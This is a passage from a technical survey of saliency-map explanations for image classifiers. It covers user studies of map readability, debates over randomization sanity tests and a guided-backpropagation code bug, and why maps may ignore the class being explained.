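People rate clear maps more highly than noisy ones, but clear maps help with only some tasks and can make a faulty network seem reliable. "Readable" can mean that a map is visually simple, that it resembles the object in the photograph, or that it helps someone do a task. These properties don't always go together. For example, an edge detector's drawing of a dog is simple and looks like the dog, but it can't help anyone predict what a network will do.

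### Measuring visual complexity

Samek, Binder and colleagues argue in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) that a map should be as sparse and non-random as possible. They saved maps as image files and compared their sizes. Compression shortens predictable patterns, so a map with large blank areas takes up less space than one full of speckle. The table gives the average file sizes, in kilobytes, of maps for 5,040 ImageNet photographs.

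| File format | Gradient | Deconvolution | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNG | 177 | 164 | 154 |
| JPEG | 22 | 18 | 13 |

The order was the same on two scene datasets. LRP also had the lowest image entropy, defined as −Σ p·log₂ p, where p is the share of pixels at each brightness level.

The methods ranked in the same order on a test of faithfulness. Samek and colleagues replaced the 100 highest-ranked regions of each image with random pixels, and the class score fell most for LRP and least for the gradient. But three methods are too few to show that simpler maps are more faithful. LRP came first on both measures, yet the maps from its usual versions hardly change with the class being explained.

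Each measure of complexity also has limitations. Entropy and the Gini index don't depend on where the pixels are. For example, a map that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1 bit whether the halves are separate or the pixels are scattered at random. File size reflects the arrangement, but it also depends on the format. Deconvolution maps were 7% smaller than gradient maps as PNG files and 18% smaller as JPEG files. The measures can also conflict with expected frequency, by which guided backpropagation on ResNet-50 is more complex than the gradient. None of the measures involves the network, so a blank map gets an excellent score, and so does a neat outline of a dog presented as the explanation for "cat".

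### Resemblance to the object

A map that covers the object exactly may be a poor explanation. In Samek and colleagues' example of a handwritten 3, marking the whole digit doesn't show why the network classified it as a 3 rather than an 8 or 9. A better map marks the horizontal bar in the middle and the empty space on the left, where an 8 would have strokes. They stress that a map need not match human intuition or focus on the object, because the network may rely on the context or a missing feature.

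Some user studies nevertheless judge a map by how well it resembles the object in the image. *Mean Opinion Score as a New Metric for User-Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2024), a study with 31 participants, counts a map of a correctly classified image as good if it highlights the matching content and bad if it misses the relevant pixels. Suppose a network recognises wolves by the snow behind them. When it classifies a wolf correctly, a faithful map would mark the snow, which would look bad to a participant who expects the wolf to be highlighted. The same participant would prefer a map that outlined the wolf, even though it would hide the network's reliance on snow.

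Ratings of trust have a similar problem. Bhusal and colleagues showed 65 graduate students gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each image came with maps from three networks, one trained ordinarily, one trained adversarially, and one trained adversarially with smoothing. The students didn't know which network was which, and rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

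| Statement | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map gives enough information to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| I trust the classification, based on this map | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's map the most comprehensible, and 15% chose the ordinary network's. They often described the ordinary network's maps as too noisy. They also trusted that network the least, although it was about 10 percentage points more accurate than the other two on both datasets. The other two were far more robust to adversarial attacks, but the students could not have seen this from the maps. The study shows that people prefer clearer maps, but not that clearer maps help them understand the network better.

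### Predicting what a network will do

A more demanding test is whether people can predict a network's answers after seeing its maps. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people to predict whether a VGG-16 network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants studied 12 similar examples along with the network's answers. Half the participants also saw LRP maps of the examples. The researchers chose LRP partly because most people in their pilot studies preferred its maps, which follow the contours of objects.

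Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, and those without maps 55.1%, a barely significant difference (p = 0.045). Both groups scored below the 71.4% that someone would have got by always answering "yes", since the network classified 10 of the 14 photographs as containing the animal. Across both groups, participants were right on 79.4% of the photographs that the network classified correctly but on fewer than half of those it misclassified.

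The maps did change what people noticed. When asked which features the network responded to, participants who saw maps mostly named features a map can highlight, such as legs, ears or an outline. These made up 83.9% of their answers, compared with 54.6% for participants without maps, who more often mentioned the background and colours. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps may draw attention away from properties such as contrast and lighting, which can affect the network's output but have no particular location in the image.

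*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger experiment of this kind, with 1,150 people and three tasks. The first network used the background to distinguish huskies from wolves. The second distinguished two families of leaves by details that laypeople would not normally notice. The third was a ResNet-50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Participants studied 15 examples in three rounds and, after each round, predicted the network's answers for seven new images shown without maps. Each score below is a group's accuracy divided by that of a group that never saw maps, so 1 means no benefit.

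| Map shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Map computed from the image alone | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

For huskies and wolves, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM helped significantly, but the plain gradient did not. Clarity seems to have mattered here, since the simplest maps, as Colin and colleagues measured them by JPEG compression, were also the most useful. A coarse patch is enough to show that a network is relying on snow. For the leaves, the plain gradient was among the methods that helped significantly, possibly because the task depended on fine details such as veins and edges. The link between simplicity and usefulness was inconclusive for that task. None of the maps helped with the foxes.

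Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on foxes because they show which parts of an image a network uses but not which features it detects in them. If the network uses the ears of both species, marking the ears doesn't show which ear shape indicates a red fox. Across the three tasks, maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike. Faithfulness scores based on removing the highest-ranked pixels did not predict how useful the maps were.

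### Spotting a faulty network

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs with a network's predictions and either gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients maps. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale.

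Participants firmly rejected networks that had learned from wrong labels or had random weights in the top layer, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong, and the maps had little influence. When a network relied on the background instead of the dog, most participants noticed that the map didn't highlight what they expected. The median rating fell from 4 for a sound network to 2 with gradient and SmoothGrad maps, but stayed at 3 with Integrated Gradients. Some participants still recommended the network. The researchers caution that people may rely more on maps in fields where they can't check the predictions themselves.

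The participants in this study could see an obviously odd background, but in practice an engineer often doesn't know what fault to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore warned only some of their 200 participants that the training images might contain misleading signals. SmoothGrad was the only saliency map in this experiment. Participants gave a faulty network a median rating of 3 when they saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not they had been warned, and 4 when they saw no explanation. The maps made people somewhat more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network.

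The same paper compares gradient maps with guided backpropagation, using SSIM rather than human judgement. The researchers added a hospital tag to the training images of one class, so the network learned to recognise that class by its tag. They also trained a network that did not rely on the tag. The three numbers in each cell are for X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs.

| Comparison | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
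|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of a tagged image, against a map that marks only the tag | 0.65, 0.51, 0.71 | 0.81, 0.76, 0.88 |
| Sound network's map of a tagged image, against a map that marks only the tag | 0.56, 0.42, 0.76 | 0.61, 0.63, 0.81 |
| Faulty and sound networks' maps of the same untagged image | 0.37, 0.32, 0.42 | 0.75, 0.66, 0.64 |

Guided backpropagation shows the tag better when the network relies on it (first row), but it also marks the tag more strongly when the network ignores it (second row), which could cause a false alarm. The third row represents an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and has only ordinary images. In that case, the guided maps of the two networks look much more alike, so they give less warning that something is wrong.

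Shared blank areas in the guided maps raise SSIM, which may explain some of the difference. The score against the tag also falls further between the first two rows for guided backpropagation (for hands, by 0.20 instead of 0.09). Someone comparing the two networks might therefore learn something from the guided maps, but an engineer usually has only one network to inspect.

### Results across user studies

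*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. Of the 47 that included a comparison without maps, 55% found a benefit, 30% found harm and 70% found no effect for at least one condition or measure, so a study can count in more than one group. The best evidence of a benefit was for finding bugs and biases in a network. The review found no convincing evidence that maps help people classify images themselves, except when the maps served as feedback for teaching people to tell similar categories apart.

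Map quality made little difference. In one study, people who estimated ages from photographs of faces were as accurate with distorted maps as with normal ones. In another, well-placed maps made participants more willing to agree with the network, whether it was right or wrong. Most of this evidence is about methods other than guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM appeared in 57% of the studies, and the next most common methods were SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and LIME.

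### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. Someone who recognises a dog by its head expects a good network to do the same. If the map outlines the head, they may conclude that the network used it, although an edge detector would produce much the same outline.

An outline of an object is weaker evidence that a network relies on that object if the method would often draw the outline even when the network relies on something else. Suppose a viewer thinks a network is equally likely to rely on the dog or on the grass. If a method outlines the dog in 95% of photographs when the network uses the dog, and in 90% when it uses the grass, seeing the outline should raise the viewer's confidence that the network uses the dog from 50% to only 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90) = 51%. If the figures were 90% and 20%, confidence should rise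 to 82%. The picture could look the same in both cases, so a viewer can't tell from its appearance how strong the evidence is.

*HIVE* (2021), a set of experiments with 50 participants each, found that people generally believed a network's predictions when they saw explanations for them, and linked this to confirmation bias. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) describes a similar bias in judging maps that highlight words in a text. Its researchers noticed that they themselves considered a map a good explanation when it marked the words they would have chosen.

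Saliency maps can mislead experts too. Müller describes a study in which maps led doctors to diagnose disease in healthy patients. In another, AI developers found an apparent fault in a few examples and stopped looking for other faults.

### The case against unreadable maps

A noisy map that nobody can interpret also explains nothing. Colin and colleagues point out that a complete list of a network's weights would be perfectly faithful but too complex to understand. If people can't follow an accurate explanation, it helps them predict the network no more than an inaccurate one would. The husky experiment supports this view, since SmoothGrad gave a significant benefit and the plain gradient did not.

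This is a good reason to make a faithful map clearer, but not to replace it with a clear map that ignores the class. In the same experiments, maps computed from the image alone never helped significantly, and in two of the three tasks participants who saw them did slightly worse than those who saw no map. A speckled map is also less likely than a crisply outlined one to convince someone that a faulty network is sound.

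Some maps don't need a human reader. Samek and colleagues suggest using them to select image regions for slower, more computationally intensive analysis. For that purpose, a speckled map is better than a clear one if it ranks the regions more accurately.

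## Do randomization tests measure what they are meant to measure?

Randomization tests can show that a map depends too little on what a network has learned, but they can't rank the methods that pass. Several of the original conclusions depend on how the researchers scaled and compared the maps. The best-supported result is that randomizing the weights in a network's last layers hardly changes guided backpropagation maps.

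### The parameter randomization test

Alongside the shuffled-label test, Adebayo and colleagues devised the parameter randomization test, which compares maps of the same image before and after replacing some or all of the network's weights with random numbers. Everything a network has learned is stored in its weights and other trained values, so a map that stays the same can't help an engineer find what the network has learned wrongly.

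The test has two forms. The cascading form randomizes the layer that produces the logits first, then each layer below it towards the image, until no learned weights remain. The layer-by-layer form randomizes a single layer and keeps the learned weights everywhere else, which isolates that layer's effect on the map.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the cascade through 17 blocks of layers in Inception v3. Their main example was a photograph of a junco, a small bird. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the researchers reported no change in the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps at any stage. SmoothGrad maps changed too, though the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out that they came to look like the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise.

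With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the bird was still recognisable after several blocks had been randomized, and SSIM and the rank correlation of absolute values reflected this similarity. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the cascade began. The photograph's outlines survived because both methods multiply by the input, while the signs became unrelated to the original ones. The plain gradient's signed correlation followed the same curve, so this measure doesn't distinguish the plain gradient map, which visibly changes, from the two maps that still show the bird.

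Grad-CAM shows the opposite discrepancy. Adebayo and colleagues count it among the methods that pass, but it would have failed on SSIM alone, because its scores were among the highest, close to those of guided backpropagation. The scores were probably high because Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, so two of them can match in most small windows even if their bright areas differ.

### A bug in the guided backpropagation code

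When Sixt and colleagues repeated the randomization test, their guided backpropagation maps differed from the published ones. They confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when early layers were randomized. The claim that these maps never change is therefore wrong. Nie and colleagues had already seen guided maps become blurry when they randomized VGG-16's first layer.

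The bug also casts some doubt on another example. Adebayo and colleagues had shown guided maps of an X-ray from two versions of Inception v4, one trained to estimate the age of children's bones and one with completely random weights. The two maps were almost indistinguishable. Sixt and colleagues did not recheck this comparison.

The rerun on VGG-16 reproduced the finding about later layers. Guided backpropagation maps stayed the same when the last layer was randomized, although that layer determines the logits. Sixt and colleagues found the same failure in the other methods whose maps barely change with the class, such as deconvolution, RectGrad and the usual versions of LRP. For this group, SSIM stayed close to 1 even after the cascading randomization had reached the convolutional layers. The methods fell into the same two groups on ResNet-50.

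In the rerun, randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map for Deep Taylor Decomposition and the positive-only version of LRP. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared the original map with both the new map and its negative, and kept the higher SSIM. This adjustment is reasonable because reversing the whole map gives no information about which pixels matter more than others. Without the adjustment, these two methods would sometimes have appeared to respond strongly to the last layer.

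### Signs, zeros and scaling

The dispute over signs began before the best-known version of the test appeared. In a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) claimed that networks with random weights produce explanations much like those of trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in a note on that paper that, for Integrated Gradients on MNIST, two choices in the analysis had produced the similarity: taking absolute values and including black pixels.

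The black pixels score zero in both maps, and shared zeros raise the rank correlation of absolute values, as in the shuffled-label test. For two random positive vectors, the correlation exceeded 0.8 when half the entries were zero in both. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, so a correlation close to 1 was almost guaranteed.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply after the output layer was randomized, but it levelled off at about 0.4 instead of zero. They traced the remaining correlation to multiplying by the image. Multiplying the same digits by two unrelated random vectors gave an average correlation of 0.42, so 0.4 is about as low as this measure can go. When the attributions kept their signs, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

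They also pointed out that the scores from Integrated Gradients add up to the difference between the logits for the image and the baseline. This sum shrank towards zero as the network was randomized, but rescaling each map for display hid the change.

In the later paper, Adebayo and colleagues reported the rank correlation both with and without signs. They accepted that the signs change but kept their warning about the pictures, and argued that a property such as a fixed sum usually can't be seen in a picture. Sundararajan and Taly agree that researchers need to learn more about how viewers interpret these maps. The remaining disagreement is mainly about what counts as the explanation, because Integrated Gradients passes the test as a list of signed numbers but fails it as a picture of absolute values.

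Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran the cascading randomization test on an Inception network, using Integrated Gradients with and without multiplying by the input. Without the multiplication, the maps looked random from the third randomized layer onwards, and SSIM was almost half as high. The signed rank correlation was close to zero for both versions. The usual version, which includes the multiplication, thus looks sensitive to randomization by rank correlation but much less so by SSIM. On the language model BERT, both versions changed after randomization, so results for photographs may not apply to text.

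They also noticed that the random weights themselves can distort the test. Partway through the Inception cascade, the infidelity of Integrated Gradients (its error in predicting how the output responds to changes in the input) rose from 2.8 to more than 12 million. They suggest that how they drew the weights made the network's output much less smooth. The later steps therefore compared the trained network with one that behaved erratically rather than one that was merely untrained.

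Scaling can change a verdict too. Adebayo and colleagues scaled each map to the range from −1 to 1, so its most extreme pixel affects all the others. Take a window where two maps are unrelated, with means of zero and variances of 0.04. With c2 = 0.0036, a usual value for this range, SSIM is

0.0036 / (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.0036) = 0.04.

Now suppose each map has one pixel elsewhere that is ten times as strong as its previous maximum. Scaling shrinks the scores in the window to a tenth of their previous values and their variances to 0.0004, and SSIM becomes 0.0036 / 0.0044 = 0.82. The maps now appear very similar, although the pattern in the window hasn't changed. Binder and colleagues instead divide each map by the square root of its average squared score, which depends less on a single pixel.

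### How much depends on the task

The digit is the only object in an MNIST image, so a network with random weights may respond mainly to the digit. If its map and the trained network's map both mark the digit, both maps could be correct, and their similarity would not be caused by a flaw in the method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) make this argument in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and suspect that the same happens with ImageNet photographs, most of which have one object near the centre.

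They express the objection as a causal graph. The task influences the trained network and also determines the images on which researchers test it, so it could confound the effect of the network on the map. They propose to average over tasks t:

Λ(x) = Σ (S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)) · P(t | x),

where S(x; M_t) is the map of image x from a network trained on task t, and S(x; M′) is the map from a random network. If Λ is not zero, the method responds to the network.

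To apply this, Yona and Greenfeld built tasks for which a trained network should need different features from a random one:

- **Half digits.** They deleted the bottom half of half the MNIST images and trained a network to tell whether an image was complete.
- **Digits with shapes.** They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
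- **Pairs of photographs.** They placed two small ImageNet photographs together in random positions. One came from a group of five classes that included espresso, and the other from a group that included baboon. The correct label was always the class from the first group. A ResNet18 reached about 77% accuracy.

Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient did equally well. For the digits with shapes, both methods marked the shape in one network and the digit in the other. For the pairs of photographs, both methods marked only the espresso in the trained network. But they marked both photographs in a random ResNet18 and in one that had not been trained on the pairs.

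These results refute the claim that guided maps are independent of the network, although they rest on example pictures judged by eye. They do not contradict the findings about the last layers, because Yona and Greenfeld compared whole networks with different convolutional filters, and those filters affect guided maps. In the photograph task, a baboon was never the correct answer, so the network could have learned to discard baboons before its final layer. Yona and Greenfeld did not test whether explaining a different class would change the guided map.

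"Confounding" is also slightly misleading. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights while keeping the image fixed, so their result is valid for the tasks they used. The new tasks cast doubt on how far it generalises, but an engineer with an ordinary ImageNet classifier still has reason to care about the result on ImageNet. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, when done carefully, may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

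### What should stay the same after randomization

Binder and colleagues were puzzled that two kinds of test gave opposite rankings of saliency methods. Guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in tests that randomized the network. But it clearly beat all three in tests that blurred the regions each map ranked highest and measured how far the class probability fell. Binder and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images, with up to 30 blurred regions per image, and tested ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0.

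They argue that a faithful map should not change completely when only the top layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no weights above them can make the output respond to it. For example, suppose the lower layers pass on pixels x₁ and x₂ but ignore x₃. The logit could be 2x₁ − x₂ before randomization and −x₁ + 3x₂ afterwards, but its gradient with respect to x₃ is zero both times. When they randomized the layers of VGG-16 above layer 12, LRP maps still left out a lake's surface and a lawn and still marked the outlines of a fish and a golf ball.

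Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. In ResNet-34, randomizing one convolutional layer near the end left the logits strongly related to their original values, because much of the signal bypassed that layer. The LRP map rightly changed little overall, with large changes only in the part that passed through the random weights.

Another argument concerns large activations. Suppose a unit receives a group of large activations and a group of small ones, each multiplied by random weights with mean zero, and every large activation is at least K times every small one. If the large group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small group contributes at least as much is at most

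1/2 − arctan(K/γ)/π,

where γ is the square root of the number of small activations divided by the number of large ones. For equally large groups and K = 10, this is about 3%. Regions with large activations will therefore tend to dominate the output before and after randomization. If there are 100 small activations for every large one, though, the bound rises to 25%, so the argument is weaker when large activations are rare. Zheng and colleagues later found that guided maps from the upper layers looked much the same without the large activations, so these can't be the whole explanation.

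These arguments give reason to expect some similarity, but not the near-identical guided maps that Sixt and colleagues found. VGG-16 has no skip connections, and random weights in its last layer change every logit. In the earlier sixteen-filter example, two sets of output weights gave true gradients at right angles to each other, even though the activations below the output layer were the same.

### Does the test favour noisy maps?

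Binder and colleagues also prove that, if two maps are not negatively related, their expected SSIM is lowest when they are unrelated. A method that ignored the network and produced random noise would therefore get an almost perfect score on a randomization test that uses SSIM.

Noise can also make real maps appear more sensitive to randomization. Suppose a map consists of a stable pattern with a variance of 1 and unrelated speckle with a variance of 3, and randomizing the network replaces the speckle with independent speckle but leaves the pattern unchanged. The correlation between the maps before and after randomization is 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25. Without the speckle, it would be 1. The noisy method would look much more sensitive than the noise-free one, although both show the same unchanged pattern.

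The gradient's result is still meaningful because, unlike random noise, the gradient gives the same map every time for the same network and image. A change in its speckle therefore comes from the weights. But Woerl and colleagues found that most of the gradient map also changes when one retrains a network from another random start, so a large change doesn't show that the map reflects what the network learned about the task.

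Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the test only to find out whether randomization affects a map at all, not to compare methods by how much their maps change. They also suggest randomizing from the bottom up, which removes the large activations early. They concede that blurring produces unusual images and that the result depends on the blurring method.

### Repairs and newer versions

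Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two repairs. The first, Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test"), averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of the image and compares these averages before and after randomization. They also randomize the layers from the bottom up.

Smoothing made the gradient and SmoothGrad look less sensitive and barely affected guided backpropagation, as one would expect if noise had made the first two look more sensitive. But the largest SSIM gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, and averaging over more than 50 noisy copies made little further difference. The noise that averaging removes therefore explains only a small part of the gap. Smoothing also changes what the test measures, because the average of signed gradient maps over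 noisy copies is SmoothGrad, so a low score for the smoothed gradient is a score for SmoothGrad.

The second repair, Efficient MPRT, avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It randomizes the whole network and measures the relative rise in the map's complexity:

q = (ξ(after) − ξ(before)) / ξ(before).

Here ξ is the map's entropy, computed with natural logarithms from the share of pixels in each of several score ranges. If the shares in four ranges change from 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% to 25% each, the entropy rises from 0.94 to 1.39, and q is 0.47. Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful method to have a positive score, because a random network's output is less certain and its map should contain less information.

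The tests covered ten methods on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and LeNet. No method was best on every task, and no method's maps became as complex as a purely random map. But entropy ignores where the scores are in a map, so q would be zero if randomization merely rearranged the pixels. q therefore can't replace a direct comparison of the maps, although it removes the advantage that methods get from speckle that changes from one network to the next.

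More recent papers still use the original test, often with changes that address some of these objections. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) reports accuracy alongside the similarity of the explanations. For a vision transformer that classifies birds, randomizing the learned class prototypes lowered the rank correlation from 1 to 0 and accuracy from 92.0% to 1.5%. Reporting both helps readers avoid blaming a method for a stable map when the network's behaviour has hardly changed.

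*GNN-VIEW* (2026) adds a baseline to the test, which it applies to graph networks that model the Earth system. It randomizes all the weights at once with five different seeds, then compares the random networks' maps with each other and with the trained network's map. For Integrated Gradients, the random networks' maps resembled each other more than they resembled the trained network's map. Comparing the random networks with each other shows how much similarity to expect from the input and the architecture alone, which a single correlation can't show.

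The order of randomization still matters. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applied three versions of the test to a method that masks parts of an image. At the fourth layer, the correlation with the original map was 0.02 when layers were randomized from the top and −0.18 when they were randomized from the bottom, but 0.92 when only that layer was randomized. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses rank correlation without signs and adds Pearson correlation. Randomizing the final classification layer lowered the rank correlation more steeply than the Pearson correlation, so the choice of measure still affects how sensitive a map appears.

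### Which objections apply to the other two tests

The shuffled-label test also compares two networks, while the change-of-class test compares two maps from the same network. The objections apply to the two tests to different degrees.

| Objection | Shuffled-label test | Change-of-class test |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in the guided backpropagation code | Unclear, since Sixt and colleagues did not repeat this test | Does not apply, since several other groups found the same result |
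| Absolute values, shared zeros and scaling | Applies, especially on MNIST | Applies, since both maps show the same image |
| Only one object in the image | Applies | Applies, unless the image contains both classes |
| Lower layers keep their activations | Applies less, since retraining can change every layer | Applies fully, since all activations stay the same |
| Noise makes maps look different | Applies | Applies |

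The change-of-class test closely resembles the first step of the cascade. Switching the class replaces the weights leading to one logit with those leading to another, while randomizing the last layer replaces them with random ones. Everything below the last layer stays the same in both cases. Some similarity between the maps is legitimate, because a pixel that no feature responds to should have a score of zero for every class. But for a photograph of a cat and a dog, the two logits depend on different features, so the unchanged activations don't justify giving both classes the same map.

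Switching the class also makes the task objection easier to address, because it only requires an image with two objects and the network doesn't need retraining. Addressing the objection with the shuffled-label test would require building a new dataset like those of Yona and Greenfeld, who only examined random weights, and then training a second network to memorise wrong labels for it.

Smoothing the maps before comparing them would work in all three tests. The entropy score would not work for a change of class, because there is no reason why the map for "dog" should be more complex than the map for "cat". Gupta and Arora raise the broader concern that both randomization tests drastically disrupt the network, and they call for subtler checks. Switching the class is already such a check, since it leaves the network unchanged.

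## Does sensitivity to labels show that an explanation is faithful?

Sensitivity to labels does not show that an explanation is faithful, and a faithful map may stay the same when the label changes. But if two classes depend on different pixels, a method that gives both classes the same map must be wrong about at least one.

### The argument against maps that ignore the class

Sixt and colleagues state the argument in terms of the network's last layer. That layer is responsible for the final prediction, so a method that ignores it cannot explain the prediction faithfully. The same reasoning applies to a change of class. Let T_A and T_B be the correct maps for classes A and B, and suppose a method returns the same map M for both. By the triangle inequality,

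‖M − T_A‖ + ‖M − T_B‖ ≥ ‖T_A − T_B‖.

If the correct maps are (1, 0) and (0, 1), they are 1.41 apart, so any map M has an error of at least 0.71 on at least one of them.

The argument holds only if the correct maps for different classes differ. They do for a photograph of a cat and a dog, but they may hardly differ for a brain scan in which the disease affects the whole brain. M must also be meant to explain one particular class. If it is only meant to show which parts of the image the network responds to at all, the correct map is the same for every class. Finally, the viewer must see only M, after rescaling has removed any difference in overall strength.

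We also can't tell from the argument which of the two maps is wrong. For a photograph of a single cat, a guided backpropagation map may be right about "cat" and wrong only about "dog". But the method would have produced the same map if the network had predicted "dog", so the map isn't evidence for "cat".

### Sensitive maps that explain nothing

One can easily construct a method that is perfectly sensitive but useless. It could seed a random number generator with the network's weights and the class number, then fill the map with the output. Changing the weights or the class would give an unrelated map, so the method would do extremely well on tests that switch the class, shuffle the training labels or randomize the weights. The same network and class would always give the same map, so running the method twice wouldn't expose it, as it would ordinary random noise.

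Another example takes a correct method and reverses its ranking of the pixels, so that the most important pixel gets the lowest score. If we do this to the maps for both "cat" and "dog", the rank correlation between them stays the same. A test that only compares maps with each other therefore can't distinguish the correct method from its reverse, because it never checks a map against what the network does when the image changes.

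### When a correct map should stay the same

Suppose a network has two classes, A and B, and the logit for B is the negative of the logit for A. The two gradient maps then differ only in sign, so their absolute values are identical. Both maps are correct, because changing a pixel moves the two logits by equal amounts in opposite directions. A class sensitivity test that compares absolute values would therefore fail the gradient even though its maps are correct.

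In any network with two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients are exact opposites whatever the logits are. The absolute gradient maps of the two probabilities are therefore identical for every image. Maps can also legitimately agree when two labels mean nearly the same thing, such as ImageNet's separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

### Adding the same function to every logit

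The gradient map can also become insensitive to the class without any change in what the network predicts. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the softmax depends only on differences between logits. If we add the same function g(x) to all of them, the factor e^g(x) cancels:

e^(S_A + g) / Σ e^(S_k + g) = e^(S_A) / Σ e^(S_k).

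Adding the same function g of the image to every logit leaves every probability unchanged for every image, but it changes the gradient of each logit by the gradient of g, which can be anything. For example, if an image has three pixels and the logits are x₁ for class A and x₂ for class B, adding 5·x₃ to both changes each logit's gradient with respect to x₃ from 0 to 5.

| | Original network | With 5·x₃ added |
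|---|---|---|
| Gradient map for A | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 5) |
| Gradient map for B | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 5) |
| Cosine between the maps | 0 | 25/26 ≈ 0.96 |
| Probability of A | 1/(1 + e^(x₂ − x₁)) | 1/(1 + e^(x₂ − x₁)) |
| Gradient of logit A minus logit B | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |

The two maps go from completely different to almost the same, although no prediction has changed. In the altered network, the third pixel is five times as bright as any other, but no probability depends on it. Each map is still faithful to its logit, because it is the logit's exact derivative, but it misleads anyone who wants to know why the network predicted A.

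The example also shows how much a measurement of class sensitivity depends on scaling. The Euclidean distance between the two raw maps is 1.41 in both networks. If we first scale each map to length 1, the distance falls from 1.41 to 0.28.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, did this to a VGG19 trained on ImageNet. They added up the activations at the top left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits then marked the upper left corner of a photograph whether the class was "soccer ball" or "maze", but maps computed from the probabilities did not change. Lerma and Lucas warn that someone could tamper with a shared network in this way, and that further training would not undo it because the training error depends only on the probabilities.

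For the same reason, ordinary training is unlikely to create a large term shared by all classes in the last layer. The training error's updates to the last-layer weights sum to zero across classes, so the average of these weights across classes stays at its small random starting value. Weight decay, a common practice that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, makes this average even smaller. But a few similar classes, such as two breeds of cat, can still share a large term if other classes balance it.

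If logit gradients can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that they mark objects at all. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a network's logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like, so the gradient gives the changes that would make an image more typical of its class. They tested this with an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Adding a training penalty that improved this rough model made the gradient maps more structured, although accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. On this view, the map for "Persian cat" would include whiskers, which are typical of the breed but don't distinguish it from other cats.

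### Explaining the difference between two classes

To explain why a network chose A rather than B, one can take the gradient of S_A − S_B. Any function shared by the two logits cancels, so the map in the example is (1, −1, 0) before and after the alteration. With more than two classes, the equivalent is the log odds of A,

log(p_A / (1 − p_A)) = S_A − log Σ e^(S_k), summed over all classes except A.

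The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) explains the log odds of a class because a single logit may respond positively to several classes. In an explanation of the log odds of "passenger car", evidence for "locomotive" counts against "passenger car" because it lowers that class's probability.

It isn't settled whether explaining logits or probabilities works better in practice. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) repeated earlier work that starts the backward pass from the probabilities, and extended it to vision transformers with good results. Some methods first needed changes, such as removing the step that discards negative values. But *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which plants a trigger pattern that the network is known to rely on, found that gradient-based methods located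 the trigger better when they explained logits, while Grad-CAM-family methods did better with probabilities.

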